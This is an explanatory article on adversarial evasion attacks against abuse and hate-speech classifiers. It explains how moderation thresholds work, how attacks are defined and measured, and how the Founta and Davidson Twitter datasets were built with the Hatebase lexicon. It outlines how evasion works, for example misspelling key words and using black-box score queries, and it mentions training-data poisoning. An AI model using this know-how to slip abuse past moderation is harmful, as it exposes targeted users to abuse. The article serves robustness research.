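# Adversarial text attacks on abuse and hate-speech classifiers: the Founta Twitter dataset and models built with the Hatebase lexicon

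## What is an abuse classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

An abuse classifier is a model that scores a text for abuse, hate speech or toxicity and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Social networks and websites with comment sections use these models because their users write far more than moderators can read. A writer can attack a classifier by changing a few letters or words of an abusive message so that its score drops below the threshold but readers still recognise the abuse. Spammers found the same weakness in email filters some twenty years ago. Researchers study these attacks by training classifiers on tweets that people have labelled, attacking the classifiers, and counting how many abusive texts get through.

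Classifiers differ in what they count as abuse. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) treat hate speech as discrimination against people for the group they belong to, and toxicity as a broader category that also includes rudeness.

### From a text to a decision

When a user submits a text, the classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, or several scores for sub-categories. The moderation software compares the score with a threshold and, depending on the result, removes the post, sends it to a human reviewer or leaves it alone.

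Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a page of older documentation for an online comment system, sets out a small but complete example. The system gets its scores from Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that the Google offshoot Jigsaw runs, and its default threshold is 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version scores below 0.8, it appears as normal; otherwise the system holds it until a moderator accepts or rejects it. (Perspective will not be around much longer: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.)

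Hartmann and colleagues describe other ways sites use the score. Some give it to moderators as guidance, some send moderators only the texts that score close to the threshold, and some with few staff automatically delete everything that scores above it. Jigsaw advises against full automation. Instead of deleting a post, a platform can also put it behind an age barrier, attach a warning or stop recommending it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to reviewers (Meta, 2022).

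Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, write the version with human review as a rule with two thresholds, a lower one τ₁ and an upper one τ₂. For a text with score p, the rule in moderation terms is:

- p < τ₁: no action
- τ₁ ≤ p < τ₂: human review
- p ≥ τ₂: removal

They then look for the pair of thresholds that catches the most true cases within a fixed number of reviews. The calculation assumes that reviewers never err and that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of all texts scored 0.7 really belong to the class. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets Perspective's scores similarly, taking 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Scores between 0 and 1 don't necessarily match such proportions, so they have to be checked against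 human labels.

Choosing the threshold is a policy decision. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence" before taking content down. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals, but it leaves more abuse online. It also helps attackers, because they don't have to lower a text's score as much to get it below the threshold.

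Outsiders can only partly see how much of a large service's moderation is automated. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) treats labels that appear at scale within seconds as probably automatic, and labels that take hours or days as probably involving people. It finds a clear split between the two. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move towards "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions.

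An attacker mainly needs to keep the text from reaching a human reviewer, who would usually see through a misspelling. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system that screens out low-quality content rather than abuse, but its routing rule is typical. Items that score below the threshold pass automatically, and only an audit sample of them is checked again. In a similar pipeline for abuse, most abusive texts with low enough scores would never reach a reviewer unless another user reported them.

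### Word lists and trained models

The simplest alternative to a trained model is a word list, which flags any post that contains a listed term. A list needs few resources, and anyone can inspect it. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that hateful posts can work through stereotype, sarcasm or metaphor without using a listed word, so a list misses them. It also flags posts that aren't hateful, because members of targeted groups reclaim slurs among themselves and people who argue against hate speech often repeat its vocabulary. Changing one letter of a listed term is enough to avoid an exact match.

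Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its scores fit the labels on thousands of texts as well as possible. The model can therefore weigh combinations of words, so that the same insult scores high in a threat and low in a news report about the threat.

In practice, a trained model still behaves in part like a word list. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to commercial services and found that the services often relied on the name of a group to predict hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best models scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive: they contained profanity or aggression but did not target a protected group. If a few words account for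 most of a text's score, an attacker can remove most of that score by changing only those words.

### Four measures

A true positive (TP) is an abusive text that the classifier flags, a false positive (FP) is a harmless text that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is an abusive text that it misses.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are abusive: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
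- F1 combines the two, and is high only when both are high: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random abusive text scores higher than a random harmless one.

The first three change with the threshold and AUC does not, so a classifier can have a respectable AUC and still miss most hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written texts in which the hate is implicit. Its AUC was 83%, but it missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Perspective ranked the texts fairly well, but the threshold was much too high for texts of this kind.

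The rarity of hateful tweets causes a second problem. Hartmann and colleagues used test sets that were half hateful, but only 0.29% of the tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter sample were hateful. The scores ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top-scoring 3.2%, but a platform that deleted all the tweets in that group would remove roughly twenty non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model that the team also tried, reached high recall only with very low precision. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use the scores to order the queue for human reviewers, who should make the decisions.

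### The attack

Let f be the victim classifier, the model under attack, and let x be a text that f correctly labels abusive. An evasion attack searches for a second text x′ that meets three conditions:

1. x′ is close to x.
2. f(x′) = not abusive, so the score of x′ lies below the threshold.
3. A human reader still judges x′ to be abusive.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) use a similar definition in *TCAB*, their collection of 1.5 million successful attacks. The classifier must label the changed text differently from the original, f(x′) ≠ f(x), ideally after changes so small that a person would give both texts the same label. On the abuse side, they attack only toxic texts. They expect the reverse to be much less common, for instance when somebody tricks another user into posting a harmless text that triggers a ban.

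In one of their examples, a classifier that sorts film reviews into negative and positive rated "the acting is amateurish" negative. Misspelling the last word as "amateirish" flipped the prediction to positive, though any reader would still take the sentence as a complaint. Another attack program replaced the word with "enthusiastic", which also flipped the prediction. But that replacement turned the sentence into praise, so the model was right and the third condition fails.

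A program can check the second condition with one query (one text submitted to the classifier). The other two are harder to check. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, explains that changes to an image can be too faint to see, but two different texts are never literally indistinguishable. Text attacks therefore require only that the perturbation (the change to the text) leave the text looking similar, as a typo does, or meaning much the same, as a paraphrase does. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts perturbations by size, into changes to characters, words and sentences. For the third condition, many attack programs use an automatic similarity score in place of a reader. But human raters are needed to establish label preservation,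 meaning that people still see abuse in the changed text.

Evasion and poisoning attacks happen at different times. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places evasion after deployment, when the model is finished and the attacker changes only its input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for example by adding mislabelled tweets to the training data, so that the finished model makes the errors the attacker wants. This kind of poisoning requires some control over the training data, whereas an evasion attacker only needs to be able to write a post.

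How hard evasion is depends a great deal on what the attacker can see. NIST describes these levels of access:

- With white-box access the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error responds to small changes in the input.
- With black-box access and scores, the attacker submits texts and reads off numbers. A change that moves the score from 0.95 to 0.90 has failed to flip the label, but it shows which direction to try next.
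- With black-box access and labels only, that same change gives no sign of progress.

In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. An attacker can also prepare texts on a substitute model in the hope that they will fool the real one too, which researchers call transfer. Of the twelve attack methods that Asthana and colleagues ran, two used white-box access, five used partial knowledge and five used only the model's outputs.

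According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on machine learning models in general typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program that can query the model directly can easily send that many, but a person typing posts would find it hard. Customers of the commercial services in the Hartmann audit have black-box access and can see the model's scores. An ordinary user of a social network usually sees less, often only whether a post stayed up or came down, and that outcome may come hours later and may reflect a human decision. White-box experiments are still useful because they test a model against the worst case, but they do not show what an ordinary user could do.

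### Counting the damage

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 abusive posts, and its classifier catches 900 of them but also flags 100 harmless posts. An attacker then rewrites each of the 900, and 720 of the rewritten posts get past the classifier.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Abusive posts missed | 100 | 820 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 100 |
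| Recall | 90% | 18% |
| Precision | 90% | 64% |
| F1 | 90% | 28% |

The attack success rate is 720 / 900 = 80%. The denominator excludes the other 100 abusive posts because the classifier missed them even without an attack. Recall after the attack is the original recall times the share of attacks that fail, or 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

TextAttack reports a real run in the same way. A film-review classifier labelled 157 of 200 texts correctly, and the attack flipped the labels of 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. Accuracy over all 200 texts fell from 78.5% to 14.5%. The attack used about 33 queries per success and changed about 15% of the words.

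The attack success rate can mislead on its own. A much worse classifier might catch only 300 of the 1,000 abusive posts, then miss 120 of those after the attack. Its attack success rate is 40%, so it looks twice as robust as the first classifier, but both catch only 180 posts after the attack.

The 18% figure also holds only if every abusive poster mounts an attack. If only one in ten did, with the same success rate, the classifier would still catch 828 of the 1,000 posts. The 720 altered posts count as evasions only if readers still find them abusive.

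Researchers have trained victim classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets. Founta and colleagues introduced the first in 2018. This Founta dataset has versions of about 80,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled abusive, hateful, normal or spam. Davidson and colleagues introduced the second in 2017. This Davidson dataset contains 24,783 labelled tweets, which they gathered using terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate-related words. Some attack papers, including *TCAB*, call the dataset "Hatebase".

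## How were the Founta and Davidson datasets made?

Abusive tweets are so rare that a random sample contains few of them, and a classifier needs thousands to learn from. The Founta and Davidson teams therefore searched for tweets containing words listed in Hatebase. They then paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small sums, to label the tweets.

### Hatebase

Hatebase went online on 25 March 2013. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* describes it as a repository of words and phrases for detecting the early stages of genocide. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that assists communities threatened by mass atrocities, was its launch partner. A Toronto company, also called Hatebase, operates it and claims in *The Platform* to have data across more than 95 languages and 175 countries. According to Global Voices' *Say What?!* (2013), the project's reasoning is that language that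 sorts people into groups is an early step towards genocide, so recording where it appears might give some warning.

Users supplied the vocabulary through an interface like Wikipedia's. Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* gave them four questions to ask before they added a term:

1. Does it refer to a specific group of people, or is it a general insult?
2. Can somebody potentially use it with malicious intent?
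3. Do third-party sources online document it?
4. Would finding it in a random tweet be potentially meaningful?

Under the second question, any word that *can* be hateful qualifies, however rarely people use it that way. That suits an early-warning system, which should miss as little as possible, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants a sample of hate speech, because most tweets with a listed word may have nothing to do with hate.

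Hatebase also collected "sightings", uses of a term with a known time and place. At first users reported them by hand. The Sentinel Project's *Meet HateBrain* (2013) describes how software then took over part of the work. The software fetched tweets containing listed terms and sorted them in three steps. It first deleted likely clinical uses, such as a term that follows "define" or "the phrase". Next it accepted terms that Hatebase considered unambiguous, either everywhere or in the country the tweet came from. Finally it checked for signs of hostility near the term and looked at the records of the term and the author. It counted a term's record as evidence of a slur if moderators and software had kept nine sightings for every one they deleted.

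In 2013 the software could locate 42% of tweets with a listed term, and these rules could settle 37% of those, so about 15% went through without a human moderator. According to Hatebase's later description, *How It Works*, the software calculates a probability that the context is hateful.

A sighting did not require hostile intent. Hatebase counted a slur even when members of the group it targeted used it among friends, on the grounds that this showed the community tolerated the word. The Sentinel Project's *Pilotfish with eggplant* (2019) gives the example of an old English slur for women that is also the Breton word for "nation". Until shortly before that post, Hatebase had kept parts of its vocabulary out of automated analysis because of such ambiguity between languages.

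Davidson et al. and Founta et al. used the Hatebase word list, not the sorted sightings, so the sorting did not remove any innocent uses from their samples.

According to its website, Hatebase retired its service in 2022, deleted its user data and deprecated the API, which let programs fetch the vocabulary. The website remains "for the time being" as an archive that people can browse. (The Sentinel Project's page still describes Hatebase as in active development, but the operator's own notice is more reliable.) A researcher repeating either collection today can look terms up in the archive, but can't be sure of getting the list as it stood in 2017.

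### The Davidson dataset

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from merely offensive language, because earlier work had tended to treat them as the same thing. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult its members. Swearing, quoted rap lyrics and slurs used among friends could be offensive without meeting this definition.

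They collected the tweets in stages:

1. They searched Twitter for tweets with Hatebase terms, which gave them tweets from 33,458 users.
2. They downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all.
3. From the timelines they drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a Hatebase term.
4. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three people judged each one, and the majority decided.

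The Davidson team used Hatebase twice, first to select users and then to select their tweets. The sample is random only within that selection. Every tweet in it contains a listed term, so it can't show how common hate speech is on Twitter, and even its harmless tweets are unusual. For example, some of the tweets that the team's classifier most confidently rated "neither" were innocuous ones included because Hatebase lists "bird".

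Workers were instructed to consider the context and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The released file contains the following labels. The last column, from the 2017 paper, gives the share of tweets on which all workers agreed.

| Label | Tweets | Share of dataset | Unanimous, as share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,430 | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Offensive | 19,190 | 77.4% | 53% |
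| Neither | 4,163 | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Total | 24,783 | 100% | 66.1% |

The paper itself gives 24,802 labelled tweets, 19 more than the file, which makes no practical difference.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the Hatebase lexicon is imprecise, since few of the tweets in their dataset were labelled as hate speech. An earlier Twitter study had labelled 11.6% of its tweets as hate speech, and Davidson's team attribute their lower figure to stricter criteria. They advise anyone who must use a lexicon to choose a short, precise list over a longer one that catches more, and they published a reduced version of Hatebase for this purpose.

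The labels are least reliable for hateful tweets, the class that matters most for hate speech research. CrowdFlower reported an agreement score of 92%, but the workers were unanimous on only about two thirds of the tweets. They were unanimous on about 70% of the tweets with a majority label of offensive or harmless, but on only about a quarter of the 1,430 with a majority label of hateful.

Some of the labels look wrong. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet about curiosity that workers had marked as hateful, perhaps because they took "curiosity" for a person. Another tweet marked as hateful objected to a sports team's name and contained a slur only because the name did. The team suspects that workers skimmed for hateful words. Workers also missed some hate, including a tweet that called people subhuman without using a slur. They tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but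 sexist terms as only offensive, which put much of the abuse of women in the offensive class.

The Davidson dataset is easy to get, which helps explain its popularity. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) offer the labelled tweets as a spreadsheet file in a public code repository, *hate speech and offensive language*. They no longer maintain the repository, and they refer its users to their later paper on racial bias in this dataset and others. The file also records how many workers chose each label, as can be seen in *Hate Speech and Offensive Language*, a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. A researcher can therefore keep only the tweets whose label was unanimous, though that would leave very few hateful ones.

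### The Founta dataset: collection

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, wanted a dataset that included more ordinary tweets. They put the share of tweets that are abusive at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. A purely random sample would have wasted most of the labelling budget, but they also knew that picking tweets by hate words biases a dataset. They therefore used boosted sampling, taking most tweets from a random sample and adding a smaller set of likely abusive ones.

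Founta and colleagues collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream, which carries about 1% of all traffic, between 30 March and 9 April 2017. For each tweet they stored details such as links, hashtags and the age of the account, and they added two measurements needed for the boosting. The first was polarity, a score from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive) for the wording, which they calculated with the software library TextBlob. The second was a count of offensive terms, based on two word lists, Hatebase and the swear-word dictionary from the site No Swearing.

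Next they filtered out spam, tweets with hardly any text, tweets that Twitter did not recognise as English, and retweets that added nothing new. From what remained they drew two samples:

- a random sample of about 70,000 tweets (87.5% of the final dataset)
- a boosted sample of about 10,000 tweets (12.5%), each with a polarity below -0.7 and at least one term from either word list

The boosted sample included only tweets that were negative in tone and contained a listed word, so hateful tweets in calm or coded language could enter the dataset only through the random sample.

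### From seven labels to four

Before paying to have 80,000 tweets labelled, Founta and colleagues tested their labels on 300 tweets, a third of them boosted. They started with seven labels from the research literature: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. The definitions overlap a lot. "Offensive" meant profanity or very rude language that insults a particular person or group. "Abusive" meant very rude or hurtful language with profanity that debases someone or something, or shows intense emotion. "Hateful" meant expressing hatred of a person or group, or insulting a group's members, because of attributes such as race, religion, disability or gender.

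In the first round, five workers judged each tweet as normal, spam or inappropriate. Those who chose inappropriate could tick one or more of the five kinds of abuse. Agreement was high, but mostly because normal tweets and spam were easy to recognise.

The second round used only the 88 tweets that workers had clearly marked as inappropriate, and usually collected around 20 judgments on each. Since 92% of these tweets came from the boosted sample, roughly 81 of the 100 boosted tweets in the trial had qualified, compared with about 7 of the 200 random ones. Boosting evidently found abuse, but workers agreed much less on the kind of abuse, and could not settle on a label for most of the tweets.

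Founta and colleagues then measured which labels workers confused. For each label, they listed the number of votes it got on each tweet. They compared two such lists, a and b, using cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 0 if the labels never occur on the same tweet and 1 if their vote counts are exactly proportional. They also calculated correlations, which show whether one label tends to get more votes than usual on the tweets where the other does.

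In the second round, the labels "offensive" and "abusive" had a similarity of 0.74 and were significantly correlated. The team merged them and "aggressive" into a single label, "abusive". They dropped "cyberbullying" because workers hardly ever chose it and bullying by definition involves repetition, which nobody can see in a single tweet. They kept "hateful" separate because it did not correlate significantly with any other label.

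The case for keeping "hateful" separate is weaker than the case for merging "offensive" and "abusive". The team merged "abusive" with "aggressive", although its cosine similarity to "hateful" was higher (0.62 versus 0.45). The correlations are probably a better guide, because cosine similarity tends to be high for any two labels that workers use often, but they come from only 88 tweets.

In a third round, workers labeled the 300 tweets with the four remaining labels: abusive, hateful, normal and spam. At least four of the five workers agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. Founta and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the simpler task. Workers still sometimes confused abusive with hateful, but less often than before.

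### 400,000 judgments

For the full dataset, five workers judged each of the 80,000 tweets. The judgments divided as follows:

| Label | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| Normal | 59% |
| Spam | 22.5% |
| Abusive | 11% |
| Hateful | 7.5% |

These are shares of individual votes, not of tweets labelled by majority vote. The amount of spam is surprising because the sample had already been through a spam filter.

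At least four of the five workers agreed on 55.9% of the tweets. Three agreed on another 36.6%, and on the remaining 7.5% the winning label had only two votes. Founta and colleagues call this very strong agreement. That seems generous, because for 44% of the tweets at least two of the five workers chose a label other than the final one. The overall figures are also weak evidence of agreement about abuse, since more than 80% of the votes were for normal or spam, where agreement had been easiest in the trial rounds. Founta and colleagues do not give separate agreement figures for abusive and hateful tweets.

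The workers came from 114 countries, but 48% were from Venezuela, followed by the United States (9.8%), Egypt (6.3%) and India (4%). Two thirds were men, about 62% were under 32, and more than half reported an annual income below €10,000. All the tweets were in English, so many of the workers were probably reading slang, irony and reclaimed slurs in a second language. Even careful workers can misjudge a tweet when they don't know how a community uses a word, because they have to rely on how the word looks.

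### How much abuse did the boosting add?

Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. They report that about 35% of the boosted tweets were abusive, while about 35% of the random tweets were normal and only about 4% were abusive or hateful.

These figures appear to be percentages of all 20,000 tweets in the comparison, not of each half. If only 35% of the random sample were normal, then normal votes could make up at most 43% of the full dataset, even if every boosted tweet were normal. The actual figure is 59%. Doubling the percentages gives the shares within each half: about 70% of votes on boosted tweets were for "abusive", and about 8% of votes on random tweets were for "abusive" or "hateful".

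Even 8% is far above the 0.1% to 3% the team expected, but the figures aren't quite comparable. The filters had removed plain retweets, non-English tweets and much of the spam, and "abusive" was now a broad label that covered emotional swearing.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of where the labels came from. Of the 400,000 votes, about 44,000 were for "abusive". The boosted sample received 50,000 votes, and 70% of them, or 35,000, were for "abusive". So about four fifths of the abusive votes went to one eighth of the tweets, and every tweet in that eighth contains a word from Hatebase or the swear-word list. By contrast, at least half of the roughly 30,000 votes for "hateful" went to random tweets, because at most 15,000 can have come from the boosted sample.

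Hatebase shaped the Davidson dataset more than the Founta dataset. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a Hatebase term, whatever its label. In the Founta dataset, Hatebase's influence is strongest on the abusive class and is mixed with that of the other word list. Founta and colleagues don't report how many boosted tweets matched each list. If a classifier trained on one dataset does well on the other, that may be partly because both teams searched for the same words. Finding out how far the classifiers rely on such words, and how that affects tweets in African American English, requires studying the trained models.

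### The release of about 100,000 tweets

Founta and colleagues published their data in April 2018 and have since marked that first version, the *Deprecated Dataset* (2018), as out of date. Its replacement has about 100,000 tweets and comes in a public and a restricted form, which differ because of Twitter's rules.

The *Public Dataset* of Founta and colleagues (2020) has an open licence and consists of tweet IDs, which researchers can use to download the tweets from Twitter. Over time, more of the IDs stop working as users delete tweets and Twitter suspends accounts, so Founta and colleagues added a second file with the full texts, each tweet's majority label and the number of workers who voted for it. To comply with Twitter's terms, they shuffled the texts so that nobody can match them to the IDs.

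Researchers must apply for the text file, the *Restricted Dataset* of Founta and colleagues (2020), and agree not to try to identify any users, not to share the data with anyone outside the request, and to cite the 2018 paper. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent researchers from publishing altered versions of the tweets in an attack study.

The text file doesn't include each tweet's author or thread, so nobody can check what a tweet was replying to. It also doesn't mark which tweets came from the boosted sample, so users can't test a classifier on the random part alone.

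The percentages in the 2018 paper do not apply to this release, because they describe votes on the earlier 80,000 tweets. The larger release may well contain a higher share of abuse, because Founta and colleagues planned in 2018 to add more boosted tweets. Anyone with access to the file can find the share by counting the labels. If an attack study identifies its data only as "the Founta dataset", readers cannot tell which version it used or how much of the data was abusive.

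### Repeated texts

The release of about 100,000 tweets also contains many duplicates. A separate file lists about 2,000 texts that occur more than once. Together they account for about 10,000 rows, a tenth of the dataset, so each repeated text appears about five times on average. Founta and colleagues attribute the duplicates to retweets, but they had removed plain retweets from the original collection and don't explain how these got in.

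Duplicate tweets cause a problem when a researcher splits the data at random. Researchers usually train a classifier on most of the tweets and test it on the rest, to measure how well it classifies texts it wasn't trained on. If one copy of a tweet ends up in the training set and another in the test set, which researchers call leakage, the classifier has already been trained on that test text and a label for it.

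Suppose the training set gets 80% of the rows, and a text occurs k times. If one copy is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is

1 - 0.2^(k-1)

A test row whose text appears twice in the dataset has an 80% chance of having a copy in the training data, and one whose text appears five times has a 99.8% chance. A test set of 10,000 rows would contain about 1,000 rows with repeated texts, so at least about 800 of them would have a copy in the training data.

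The effect on ordinary accuracy is small. A classifier that gets 90% of new texts right, and all the texts it was trained on, would score 91% on a test set where a tenth of the texts were also in the training data. Duplicates can distort an attack experiment in more ways. The classifier may be unusually confident about a text it was trained on, so an attack on that text needs more changes or fails. A text with five copies in the test set counts five times in the attack success rate. If the experimenter adds altered tweets to the training data as a defence, some may be altered versions of test tweets, which makes the defence look better than it is.

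Deleting the copies before dividing the data, or putting all copies of a text on the same side, fixes this problem. Asthana and colleagues took a similar precaution in *TCAB* when they divided their collection of successful attacks. A single tweet can yield a dozen altered versions, and they kept all of these with the original. But that precaution applies to programs that learn to detect attacks. To train the victim classifiers, they divided the Davidson tweets at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

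The Davidson dataset needs a check for duplicates too, because its makers did not exclude retweets. Its tweets also come from the timelines of a fixed group of users, so a random split can put one person's tweets in both the training and test sets. A classifier may then score well partly by learning that person's habits.

### From several labels to two

An attack study usually needs only two labels, abusive and harmless, so that a successful attack has a clear meaning. Researchers have to decide what to do with the middle categories, and the decision changes the task a great deal:

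| Dataset | Counted as abusive | Counted as harmless | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hateful, offensive | Neither | 83.2% |
| Davidson | Hateful | Offensive, neither | 5.8% |
| Founta (80,000 version) | Abusive, hateful | Normal, spam | 18.5% of votes |
| Founta (80,000 version) | Abusive, hateful | Normal (spam left out) | 23.9% of votes |

*TCAB* uses the division in the first row. In the appendix, Asthana and colleagues describe their "Hatebase" task as classifying 24,783 tweets as toxic or non-toxic, and report that 83.2% are toxic. The Davidson dataset has 1,430 hateful tweets and 19,190 offensive ones, for a total of 20,620, which is 83.2% of 24,783. No other combination of the three labels gives that figure.

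This merger removes the distinction between hateful and merely offensive tweets that Davidson and colleagues built the dataset to draw. Only 6.9% of the "toxic" tweets are hateful. If the test set is a random tenth of the data, *TCAB* would have about 2,060 toxic tweets to attack, of which only about 140 would be hateful. The success rate would therefore mostly measure attacks on offensive tweets, and it would hardly change if the hateful ones were easier or harder to attack.

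The merger also makes toxic tweets the majority of the Davidson dataset. By contrast, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets are a fraction of a percent of Twitter, and toxic comments make up less than 10% of the other two abuse datasets in *TCAB*. On the merged Davidson dataset, a rule that calls every tweet toxic would be right 83.2% of the time and reach an F1 of 91%. The classifiers that Asthana and colleagues trained were right between 93.9% and 95.8% of the time, which is a smaller improvement than a reader might assume from those figures alone.

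A victim classifier that learned from such data has seen few harmless tweets, and every one of them contained a word that Hatebase lists.

For the Founta dataset the obvious merger is abusive with hateful, which leaves the spam. Counting it as harmless gives the classifier more varied harmless texts, but advertisements are easy to tell from abuse, so they can flatter its scores. Leaving it out makes the test harder and less like Twitter. In both cases the merged class includes tweets that fit the definition of "abusive" because somebody swore with strong feeling. When an attack gets one of those past the classifier, it counts as a success in the experiment, though few moderators would have wanted the tweet removed in the first place.

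## What does a classifier trained on these tweets learn?

A classifier trained on these tweets mostly learns which words go with which label. This is enough for it to do well on other tweets from the same dataset. It does much worse on texts from elsewhere, and it flags many harmless sentences because of a single word.

### Training a victim classifier

The simplest victim classifiers use logistic regression on n-grams, here runs of one, two or three consecutive words. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained one on each of five Twitter datasets, including the Davidson and Founta datasets. They cut each word down to its stem, kept at most 10,000 n-grams per dataset, and gave each n-gram in a tweet a value x, which is higher for n-grams that are rare in the rest of the dataset. With two labels, such a classifier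 calculates

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the constant b and the weights w. An n-gram with a large positive weight pushes the score towards "abusive" wherever it appears. The model can't connect words that are more than three apart, so "nobody should say" at the start of a long sentence doesn't change the weight of an insult at the end.

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are much larger neural networks that their developers first trained on huge amounts of ordinary text to predict missing words. To fine-tune one, a researcher adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled tweets. For *TCAB*, Asthana and colleagues made 50 passes through the Davidson training tweets, adjusting the model very slightly at each step. These networks represent each word based on the words around it, so a fine-tuned BERT could in principle treat a quoted insult differently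 from a direct one if the training tweets contain enough examples of both.

On the Davidson test tweets, BERT and RoBERTa each reached 95.8% accuracy and XLNet reached 93.9%, with AUCs between 0.979 and 0.987. Always answering "toxic" would score 83.2%. Relative to that baseline, BERT and RoBERTa cut the error rate by three quarters and XLNet by a little less than two thirds. The models clearly learned something, though "toxic" here includes all tweets that are merely offensive.

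Classifiers perform much worse when hateful tweets have their own label. The logistic regression figures below come from the 2019 paper, and the BERT figures come from *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022).

| F1 for each label | Davidson, logistic regression | Davidson, BERT | Founta, logistic regression | Founta, BERT |
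|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Offensive or abusive | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Neither or normal | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The two teams split the data differently, and only the logistic regression had a spam label for the Founta tweets, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the gap between the rows is large in every column. In each dataset, about two thirds of the tweets that the logistic regression classified as hateful had another label. This is to be expected, since the workers rarely agreed on hateful tweets.

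### A few words decide

The two datasets encourage reliance on single words in slightly different ways. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a Hatebase term, so a classifier has to learn which terms go with "offensive" and which, like "bird", go with "neither". In the Founta dataset, most abusive tweets probably come from the boosted sample, where every tweet contains a listed word, and most harmless ones from the random sample, so the presence of a listed word is itself a good clue to the label.

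Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested how strongly a single word can affect a classifier's label. They ran their classifiers on tweets from a separate general collection that contained either a reclaimed variant of a racial slur or a sexist insult that people also use casually. The Founta-trained classifier labelled more than 90% of the tweets with the reclaimed term hateful, and nearly all the others abusive. The Davidson-trained classifier divided them between hateful and offensive. Both classifiers labelled almost all the tweets with the sexist insult offensive or abusive. They classed hardly any tweet with either word as harmless, regardless of the rest of its text. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the number of false alarms is unknown, but it is hard to believe that virtually all of them were abusive.

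BERT relies on particular words too. Maronikolakis and colleagues used LIME, which deletes words from a text and records how the score changes, to find the words that contributed most to "hateful" predictions. Many were slurs, but the top ten also included "feminist" and "border" for the Davidson dataset, and "Muslims", "Arabs" and "insult" for the Founta dataset. Those words are common in news and political argument, so a classifier that treats them as signs of hate will make mistakes there.

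### Off the home dataset

If a classifier has mainly learned the vocabulary of one dataset, it should fail on others. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested this before they turned to attacks. They took four model designs from earlier papers, from logistic regression on short character sequences to neural networks that process a text word by word, and trained each on four datasets:

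- comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, some of them personal attacks
- the Davidson dataset, with hateful tweets against all the rest
- a set of racist, sexist and ordinary tweets
- a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims

Gröndahl and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, with the lowest on the Davidson dataset (0.63 to 0.70). Model design made little difference, as the best and worst models were at most 0.07 apart on any one dataset. They concluded that even the neural networks had probably learned something close to simple n-grams.

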